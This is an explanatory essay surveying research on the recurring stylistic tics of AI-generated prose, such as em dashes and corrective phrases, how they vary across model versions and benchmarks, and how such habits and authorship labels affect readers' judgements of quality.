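The GPT models have moved away from human word use. Astra diverges from it 8% more than Sol does, and also more than the much older GPT-4.1, even though its articles contain almost as few flourishes as the human ones. Its typical tics are qualifications. It uses corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people do, and "does not establish" 275 times as often as Claude. A model can overuse such phrases while using few flourishes, so the two measures can disagree.

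Graphite found nearly 13,000 tics across the nine models in the first study, and 65% of them belonged to only one model family. Ethan Smith, who runs Graphite, told Franzen that he sees no steady progression for better or worse, and that each model is "just sort of different".

### The rise and fall of the em dash

The em dash, the long dash that can replace a comma, a colon or a pair of brackets, was at first a novelty in AI writing, then a joke, and is now rare. In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke notes that GPT-3.5 didn't overuse it, GPT-4o used it about ten times as often, and GPT-4.1 used it even more.

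In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had 12 models write essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so even GPT-4.1 stayed within the human range. *Jane Eyre* has a dash every 90 words, according to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, or about 11 per 1,000, which is close to GPT-4.1's rate.

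Goedecke's preferred explanation for the rise in dashes is that models were trained on old books. Court filings show that Anthropic began scanning printed books in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar and that many of the books were old. Dashes in English peaked around 1860 at about 3.5 per 1,000 words, compared with 2.5 to 2.75 in recent decades. That difference is too small to explain the rise by itself, because a model that copied the 1860 rate would use only a third as many dashes as GPT-4.1. Goedecke calls the theory largely speculation and wonders why, if old books are the cause, the rest of the models' prose doesn't read like *Moby-Dick*.

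Freeburg traces the habit to Markdown, a notation that uses plain characters such as hyphens and asterisks to mark headings, lists and bold text. On this account, models learn from Markdown to separate units of text with dashes, and the em dash survives when a user forbids formatting because it is also ordinary punctuation. GPT-4.1 fits this account. When Freeburg asked it for flowing prose without formatting, it dropped headings and lists but still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words. Opus 4.6 doesn't fit, because the same instruction cut its rate from 9.1 to 0.2.

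Freeburg attributes the difference to post-training but concedes that a theory compatible with both results is hard to test. There is little evidence that the em dash habit exists before post-training. The base version of Llama 3.1 wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, far fewer than people typically do.

Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had added more em dashes because users liked them, and went on, "Now I think we have too many". This is the most direct evidence of the cause, but it is weak evidence about how OpenAI trained the model. RLHF can turn a slight preference into a conspicuous habit, and this may be an example. Dialect is an unlikely cause, since Goedecke found only about 0.2 em dashes per 1,000 words in a collection of Nigerian English.

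By then the dash had become embarrassing to use, and younger internet users called it the "ChatGPT hyphen". Bryan Vance, a journalist in Portland, spends 40 hours a week visiting grocery stores for his newsletter, but a stranger on Reddit accused him of having ChatGPT write it. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) reports that in May 2026, social media users accused Nike of using AI in a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner. Besides the dash, the post had another clue in its last sentence, which began "This isn't just history".

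In November 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would finally obey users who told it to avoid em dashes. He called this a "small-but-happy win". In *The Optionality Trap*, Lamba takes that phrase as a sign of how persistent the habit was. Newer models use few em dashes even without such a request. Freeburg measured 1.4 per 1,000 words for GPT-5.4, and Astra's rate in Graphite's articles is 88% below the human rate. Opus 5 still used 2.92 per 1,000 words, close to the human rate, but Opus 5.5 uses 0.015, or about one in 67,000 words.

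Gregory Druck of Graphite guesses that the companies test for notorious tics and try to remove them. If so, they can evidently nearly eliminate one within a single version, but the 4% fall in Opus 5.5's total suggests that the other tics don't disappear with it. The count could also miss a substitute for the em dash. Graphite counts long dashes and double hyphens as em dashes, so a model that switched to a single hyphen with spaces, as in Fable 5's "So yes - calendar it", would seem to have stopped using them.

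### Ranking models by their tics

*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tried to use figures like these to rank 18 models from most to least formulaic, and found that hardly any of the ranks were reliable. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh all work for Slashy, a company that makes an AI email program, so they have a commercial interest in the results, but they do report several findings that count against their own score.

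They wrote 112 tasks for emails, essays, social media posts and workplace chat, such as declining a discount or reporting a delay. Each model attempted each task up to ten times. Exceeding the requested length counts for 35% of the score, repeating the same opening for 30%, uniform paragraphs for 20%, and overusing any of 16 fixed constructions for 15%.

To measure repeated openings, the researchers compared the first five words of a model's answers to the same task. If *p* is the average share of answers that begin with the most common opening, and *N* is the number of answers per task, the score is

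100 × (*p* − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)

A model that never repeated an opening would have a *p* of one tenth, because each opening would occur once in ten answers. Subtracting 1/*N* brings its score to zero. A model that began seven of its ten answers the same way would score 67. Mistral Large scored 91, so about nine in ten of its answers to a typical task began the same way. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 25, or about three in ten. Leaving out greetings such as "Hi Carol" lowered Mistral's score by only about one point.

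Overall, Mistral Large had the worst score, 40.6, and Kimi K2.6 the best, 21.1. When the researchers redrew the set of tasks at random 500 times and ranked the models each time, only Mistral's rank held steady. DeepSeek V4 Pro could rank anywhere from eighth worst to best, mainly because three of its 1,120 answers ran to more than 2,000 words when the task asked for 25 to 70.

The researchers also tried 500 random sets of weights for the four measures, and none reproduced the original order. Rankings also varied with the kind of writing. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best score in workplace chat and the second worst in social media posts. Whether one model has fewer tics than another therefore depends on which tics are measured and in what kind of writing. Graphite's trends are more reliable than an overall ranking because each follows one measure through successive versions of the same model family.

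### How both studies can be right

Roongta and colleagues also considered scoring vocabulary by how far a text runs before it repeats too many words, assuming that formulaic prose uses a narrow range of words. They dropped this measure because all 18 models used a more varied vocabulary than people did in all four kinds of writing. In emails, the models scored between 107 and 150, compared with 101.5 for old messages from the energy company Enron. The gap in tweets and chat messages may be partly due to how short the human texts were, but the human and AI emails were similar in length.

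This finding is compatible with Graphite's thousands of tics, because vocabulary variety depends on repetition within one text, while a tic is a phrase repeated across many texts. Ten emails can each have a varied vocabulary and still all begin "Thanks for sending this over". Mistral Large repeated its openings far more than the other models did, but its vocabulary was about as varied as theirs.

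The studies also seem to disagree about the em dash. Every model in *SlopBench* used it far more than people did, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Graphite places well below the human rate. The different human baselines are enough to explain this. Graphite's web articles contain roughly three em dashes per 1,000 words. The Enron emails and tweets in *SlopBench* contain practically none, and its chat messages contain 0.041 per 1,000 words. A model that used 1.5 per 1,000 words, the lowest average in *SlopBench*, would be at about half the rate of Graphite's articles and 37 times the rate of the chat messages.

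On the early favourites, the two studies agree. In *SlopBench*, the typical model uses "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people do.

### One prompt and one kind of article

Graphite gave every model the same prompt, with no instruction to imitate people or avoid tics. But two models can look alike under one prompt and differ widely under another. In Freeburg's experiment, GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.6 used em dashes at similar rates when Freeburg just asked for an essay. When the prompt ruled out formatting without mentioning dashes, GPT-4.1 used them 48 times as often as Opus 4.6. Length also mattered, as Opus 4.6's rate rose to 12.9 per 1,000 words when Freeburg asked for 5,000-word essays.

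Some tics also appear mostly outside web articles. Users complain about "load-bearing" mostly in programming sessions, and "Elara" is a character name in stories. If Anthropic had made Claude's articles plainer and changed nothing else, Graphite's figures would show the same improvement. Testing whether Claude has fewer tics overall would require repeating the comparison with bug reports, stories and chat replies, using several prompts for each.

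### When people write like the models

Graphite has good reason to use human articles from before ChatGPT. Its earlier research found that about half of new online articles since early 2025 have been mainly AI-generated, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

Suppose the model under study, which uses "this matters" 116 times as often as people do, wrote half of a sample labeled as human. The phrase's average rate in the sample would be (1 + 116)/2, or 58.5 times the true human rate. The model's measured overuse ratio would fall from 116 to 116/58.5, just under 2. With this mixture, the ratio stays below 2 however much the model overuses an expression, so neither "this matters" nor any other expression would count as a tic.

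An old baseline avoids this problem but doesn't reflect later changes in how people write and talk. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 730,000 hours of podcasts, in which "delve", "showcase" and "meticulous" became more common after the release of ChatGPT. The same researchers ran an experiment with 496 people and found that even a short exchange with a chatbot could lead them to use words it overuses in a later task. If people now use a word twice as often as they did in 2021, a model's overuse ratio of 4 against the old text would be 2 against current usage.

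It is harder to tell what has changed in written text. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that em dashes in US congressional press releases more than doubled in 2025, even within the same offices. The study doesn't identify the cause. The releases should count as human writing if staff picked up the habit from reading AI prose, but not if chatbots wrote them.

Text that a person wrote and a model polished falls between human and AI writing. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), AI rewriting made texts by different people more alike. According to 爱范儿, the rewriting cut the variance in the texts' complexity by 21% to 50%. A human baseline full of polished text would therefore make human writing look more uniform than it is.

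Other people are avoiding the models' habits. Druck told Franzen about a presenter who paused to explain that a person had put the em dash on a slide. If enough writers give up the dash, even a model that uses it at the old human rate will seem to overuse it.

### GPT-6.1, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2

Graphite's comparison ends with Astra and Opus 5.5, so it doesn't cover GPT-6.1, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise one another's writing, including texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. They had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models to name the model that wrote each text, without a list of candidates.

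Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Opus 5.5 did so even for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which came out after it. The newer models therefore still have a recognisable family style. Specific versions were much harder to identify. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026, possibly because it knew too little about models that new.

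The models' explanations partly match Graphite's counts. GPT hedges its claims and points out gaps in the evidence, while Gemini uses many intensifiers and clichés. But the explanations are descriptions, not measurements, and the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that led to its answer.

The test also suggests that a family's style can change abruptly. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of K2.6's to Moonshot. The three best detectors attributed texts from the next version, K3, to Claude at least 89% of the time. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with Anthropic's reports that Moonshot had trained on Claude's output. A detector that has no information about K3 might default to a familiar name, but all three also identified Claude's dry wit in K3's texts.

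The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.2 and other models 900 questions in English with no special instructions, 爱范儿 reports. Fable 5.2's answers were 43% shorter than those of Fable 5.1, and em dashes fell from 6.4 per answer to about one in every 20 answers. Shorter answers explain little of the drop in em dashes, because the rate per word also fell by more than 98%.

Fable 5.2 also gave the answer first more often and wrote more directly. But its estimated win rate against the other version for natural expression was only 25%. Losing its most notorious tic evidently wasn't enough to make it sound more natural, and its shorter, blunter answers may have made it sound less natural.

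## What tics do to readers' judgement of quality

Word counts can show whether a tic has spread or faded, but not whether readers are right to think the prose has got worse. In July 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" suggested that older models had written no better, and that people had used chatbots so heavily that the mannerisms had begun to grate. As evidence, roon noted that few people had complained about Claude's vocabulary six months earlier. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, supported the idea. Miles Brundage replied that some of Claude's uses of "spine" would have seemed odd from a person a year before. Another objection was that some human writers stay fresh however much of their work one reads.

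The evidence about timing fits both views. Claude's use of "load-bearing" apparently jumped with Opus 4.7 in April. If so, nobody would have complained about it in January, six months before July, whether or not heavy use makes phrases annoying.

Newcomers' reactions would be more informative. If overexposure explains everything, someone who has never used a chatbot should like Opus 5's prose as much as Opus 4.6's, and a heavy user should be tired of both. If Brundage is right, the newcomer should stumble over the odd phrases on first reading. Overexposure is a poor explanation for why heavy users advised one another in August to go back to Opus 4.6, whose habits they presumably knew well.

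If the objection about human writers is right, a month of reading one good essayist should tire people less than a month of reading Claude. That may be true, but few people read one essayist for hours every working day, so we can't tell from ordinary experience.

A phrase can also put readers off because they take it as a sign that a machine wrote the text. They need to have seen it often enough to recognise it, but they needn't be tired of it. In an experiment, it is easy to mistake this reaction for dislike of the phrase itself or of its repetition.

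### One phrase, read without knowing the year

Zamaraeva and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of a phrase on readers from the effect of its repetition. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of "rather than" in papers on language technology, with the surrounding sentences, and marked the uses that annoyed them. They didn't know whether each paper was from 2019 or 2026. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses.

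The readers were equally tired of the words in both sets, so tiredness alone can't explain the difference. The annoying uses tended to describe the rejected alternative less favourably. For example, "meaningful signals rather than artifacts" praises one thing by disparaging another. The annoying uses also more often rejected a position that no competent researcher would defend. So the newer papers seem to use the phrase differently as well as more often.

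Both readers expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more, and the surrounding sentences may have revealed the year. They also seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. Both readers regularly review papers, so they had seen the construction many times, and someone who hadn't might not have noticed it in the same sentences. One reader reported that labelling so many examples had made them more alert to some uses, which is a small sign that exposure matters.

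Repetition matters even if readers judge each use separately. At about one use per 1,000 words, a paper of 7,700 words contains roughly eight. If each independently has a 10% chance of annoying a given reader, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%. This is close to the researchers' finding that each reader was annoyed by at least one use in about half of the 2026 papers. A typical 2019 paper had only about 0.6 uses, so even if a tenth of those had been annoying, only about 6% of papers would have contained one.

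People can also dislike wording the first time they see it. Participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, for example, usually rejected whichever version of an answer had more jargon. But jargon makes a text harder to follow, so this result probably applies more to jargon like "gated on" than to easily understood words like "delve".

### What heavy use teaches a reader

Heavy users of chatbots notice things that other readers miss. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to sort 300 articles, half from American publications and half written by AI models from the same headlines. In the first batch of 60, four people who didn't use chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also labelled about 52% of the human ones as AI, which is little better than guessing. Five people who often used chatbots for writing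 caught 93% and mislabelled few human articles. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once, although they had no training or feedback on their answers.

The frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%, including "not only ... but also" and lists of exactly three items. They mentioned grammar and punctuation in 25%, and a lack of originality in 24%. The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word, while the frequent users recognized particular ones, such as "testament" and "crucial". One frequent user said that a conclusion full of such words made them think the text was by AI.

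This knowledge can be specific to the models a reader has used. One frequent user, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, identified only 80% of Claude's articles as AI-written and mistook 30% of the human-written articles in the same batch for AI. Heavy use also doesn't reveal every tic. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, but only one of the five frequent users mentioned the names.

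These results support part of roon's argument, because frequent users do see the models' habits more clearly. But Russell and colleagues measured recognition and didn't ask whether readers enjoyed the articles less. The frequent users also wrote or edited, for a living or in their spare time, and may have read more closely than others for that reason.

Most people seem to act only on the best-known signs of AI writing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI drafts to match their own style. They removed 23% of the 254 em dashes but seldom removed words associated with AI, which suggests those words didn't bother them.

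There is also some indirect evidence about growing exposure from *PRISM-X* (2026), which surveyed the same people in November 2023 and September 2025. The share who used chatbots daily rose from 5% to 32%, but 92% still agreed with the description they wrote in 2023 of how they wanted an AI to behave. Heavy use evidently hadn't overturned their general preferences. But someone who asks for clear and honest answers could still have come to hate "load-bearing", and this question wouldn't reveal it.

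Repetition doesn't put everyone off. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that some users of a chatbot ask for nearly identical stories again and again. These users chose the repetition, whereas people who find the same metaphor in every bug report did not.

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read more or less AI text and then compared their judgements, so it is hard to say how much of heavy users' irritation comes from exposure and how much from the kind of people who become heavy users.

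### Trained readers and everyone else

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found that whether tics make a text seem worse depends on the reader. They asked writers from leading American graduate writing programmes and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which. Twenty-eight of the readers came from the same writing programmes, and 516 were college graduates with no such training.

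At first the models worked only from a prompt with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. The researchers then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors and repeated the comparison. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The figures for the prompted models were calculated from the odds ratios in the paper.

| Question | Readers | Prompted models | Models trained on one author |
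|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Which is better written? | Other graduates | 57% | 70% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Other graduates | 51% | 80% |

The trained writers clearly disliked the ordinary models' prose, while the other graduates slightly preferred it, at 57%, to the human writers' work. The graduates hardly agreed with one another, but their overall preference is still hard to reconcile with the idea that AI prose repels anyone who reads it with fresh eyes. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers also preferred the AI passages.

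A commercial detector flagged 97% of passages from prompted models as AI-written, but only 3% of those from models retrained on one author's books. Before retraining, the higher a passage scored on the detector, the less the trained writers liked it. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of that link. After retraining, it accounted for 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Clichés therefore seem to have done some harm, but together with two other features of style they accounted for only about a quarter of the link. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of removing tics. A model trained on all of Annie Ernaux's books will also choose different details and build its paragraphs differently, and any of those changes could be why the trained writers preferred its prose.

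The study didn't record how much AI prose each reader had seen. The trained writers may have recognised the models' habits, or they may also dislike the same clichés in human fiction. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) suggests training changes what people look for. Non-experts tended to like elaborate language that was still easy to read, while the readers who strongly favoured human stories preferred more varied themes and a less relentlessly positive mood.

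Readers' judgements also depend on how researchers word the question. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), 101 people read pairs of stories, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, without knowing who wrote which. The AI story was judged kitschier in 59.5% of all ratings, and in 85.1% of ratings from people who defined kitsch as emotionally charged content. Readers could evidently detect kitsch without authorship labels, but a reader can find a story kitschy and still enjoy it.

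### When readers think a machine wrote it

The simplest way to isolate the effect of believing that AI wrote a text is to change only its label. Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans did this in 16 experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average when readers learned that ChatGPT had written the text. Presenting the AI as a collaborator, or giving it human traits, didn't reliably reduce the drop.

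A smaller experiment found no clear penalty for naming Claude as the author. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people one of two very short stories by Claude. Readers who saw a human author's name gave an average rating of 4.72 out of 7, and those who saw Claude's name gave 4.52. That 4% gap could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, so it doesn't contradict Berg's result. The stories with no author line scored lowest, at 4.37.

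The label had a much larger effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They typically guessed that the human author had spent 148 minutes on it and that Claude had spent six. People who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had Claude's name on it, but AI enthusiasts were not.

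*Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, varied both who wrote a story and who readers were told had written it. In the first study, 1,498 people each read one story. They rated the AI-generated story higher, but they also gave higher ratings when told that a person had written their story. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) puts the AI stories' advantage at 6% for quality and 8% for how engaging they were. Berg found that labelling a story as AI-written lowered ratings by about as much, so recognising a story as AI-written could cancel its advantage.

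Outside experiments, readers are seldom told whether AI wrote a text, so they have to guess. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. The essays improved after ChatGPT's release, especially in grammar and clarity. But applicants who submitted AI-written essays were less likely to get in than similar applicants who didn't. After adjusting for essay quality, the researchers estimate that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 2.6 percentage points, or about six points in total for a typical applicant who used AI.

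The researchers also had five admissions officers rate essays and guess which ones AI had written. The officers guessed moderately well, and they gave lower ratings to the essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and whether AI had written them. This is consistent with tics lowering ratings by raising suspicion. But the programme had banned AI, so the officers may have been penalising applicants for breaking a rule. The quality scores came from a language model, which may have missed real faults that the officers saw.

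Readers also suspect the wrong texts. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers tried to tell a human translation from a machine's. Those who relied on popular beliefs about AI, such as that the em dash is a classic sign of it, did no better than chance. Some called the human translation "flat" and "mechanical" and took it for the machine's. The frequent users in Russell and colleagues' experiment also mistook some human articles containing "delve" or "crucial" for AI writing.

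This makes blind preferences harder to interpret. *How long before run-on sentences are preferred to em-dashes?* reports an argument that many such tests measure how well people's rules of thumb identify AI. On this view, readers try to choose the human text but sometimes mistake strange or difficult human writing for a machine's. This could partly explain the result of the *Times* quiz. It doesn't explain *Bot or not* well, because the researchers told every reader who the author supposedly was and the AI stories still did better.

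Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make readers react worse to an AI label. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that people with higher AI literacy reacted more positively on learning that AI had helped with a text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that disclosure raised trust in research abstracts, while readers who were told nothing often became suspicious of text written entirely by people. If heavy users resemble the people with high AI literacy, their irritation probably isn't just prejudice against AI.

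AI judges can be more sensitive to authorship labels than people are. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), both chose between human and AI versions of a story in various styles. For a Cockney version, people chose the AI's text 48% of the time with correct labels and 60% with the labels swapped. For AI judges, the figures were 23% and 90%.

Learning that AI wrote a passage can also change a judgement that a reader has already made. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes how trained writers reacted when they learned that they had preferred an AI's passage to a human one. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some decided that the purpose of writing lay in the process and the intention behind it. The quality of the passages hadn't changed, but the writers now cared about something that a blind comparison can't measure.

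### Hollow writing

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the arguments about surface habits miss the main problem. In a comment quoted in *Model Style Is So Cringe*, he calls the contrast "It's not X—it's Y" superficial and says the real sign of AI writing is hollowness, meaning polished prose with mundane ideas. He finds the verbal habits "mildly annoying", but when the writing is hollow, he says, "I feel the writer is wasting my time".

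The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025). "Slop" is a popular word for low-quality AI text. The researchers asked 19 people, including writers, linguists and philosophers, what they meant by it, and sorted the answers into seven kinds of fault. Three professional copy-editors then each read 71 news articles and 41 short answers to search queries. They decided whether each text was slop, then marked every passage that had one of the faults.

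Of the texts that all three readers saw, 75% had structural faults, the most common kind of problem. This category covers repetition and formulaic sentence patterns and is the closest to a tic. Problems of tone appeared in 71% of the texts, irrelevant material in 69%, and factual errors in only 31%.

The editors agreed fairly well on where the problems were but hardly at all on which texts were slop. For each pair of editors, between 64% and 80% of the marked passages overlapped. When judging whether a text was slop, the three pairs scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A measure better suited to uneven verdicts gave 0.07 to 0.21, which is still low.

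Overall, irrelevance was the strongest predictor of a slop verdict, followed by low information density and poor tone. All seven faults made the verdict more likely, and the differences between the leading ones were small. In news articles, structural faults were common but didn't significantly predict the verdict. In the short answers, structural faults and factual errors were the strongest predictors.

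This supports Narayanan's view for articles, where empty or irrelevant material seems to matter more than repetitive form. But an editor who had already called a text slop may have looked harder for faults in it. The method also can't measure the effect of a phrase that recurs across many texts. If "testament" appeared once in each of 71 articles, an editor would have no repetition to mark in any of them, but might be tired of the word by the end.

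*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) also found that online reviewers who suspected a book was written by AI complained much more of shallow content than other reviewers did, by 0.9 standard deviations. One suspicious reviewer wrote, "Vague and useless. Written by a chatbot?" This reviewer seems to have disliked the book first and blamed AI afterwards. The admissions officers may have done the same, in which case their low ratings would partly explain their suspicion.

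*Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) collects the wide range of reasons people gave for flagging real texts as AI-written. These include the single word "whilst", curly quotation marks and "a lot of words about not much". Some people cited vague language, and others cited writing that was "suspiciously sophisticated".

If hollowness matters most, removing the tics from a text and leaving its ideas alone should improve it only a little. The model that Paech and colleagues retrained fits this prediction. It lost most of its stock phrases, but its writing score hardly rose. However, that score came from GPT-5, whose verdicts on slop matched the editors' no better than chance even when Shaib and colleagues gave it their full guide. GPT-5 called 8% of the texts slop, compared with 34% for people. The editors hardly agreed with one another either, so the mismatch isn't entirely due to GPT-5.

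A better test would need human readers and pairs of texts that differ only in their tics. Much of the material already exists. Stony Brook University's *Can AI Writing be Salvaged?* (2025) describes an earlier project by Chakrabarty and others in which 18 professional writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 AI-written paragraphs and sorted the edits by the fault they corrected. Researchers could apply only the edits that remove clichés, then show the original and edited paragraphs to heavy users of chatbots and to people who have rarely used them. If both groups preferred the edited versions equally, the clichés themselves would be the problem. If only the heavy users preferred them, that would support roon's view, provided the researchers also asked readers which paragraphs they believed a machine had written.
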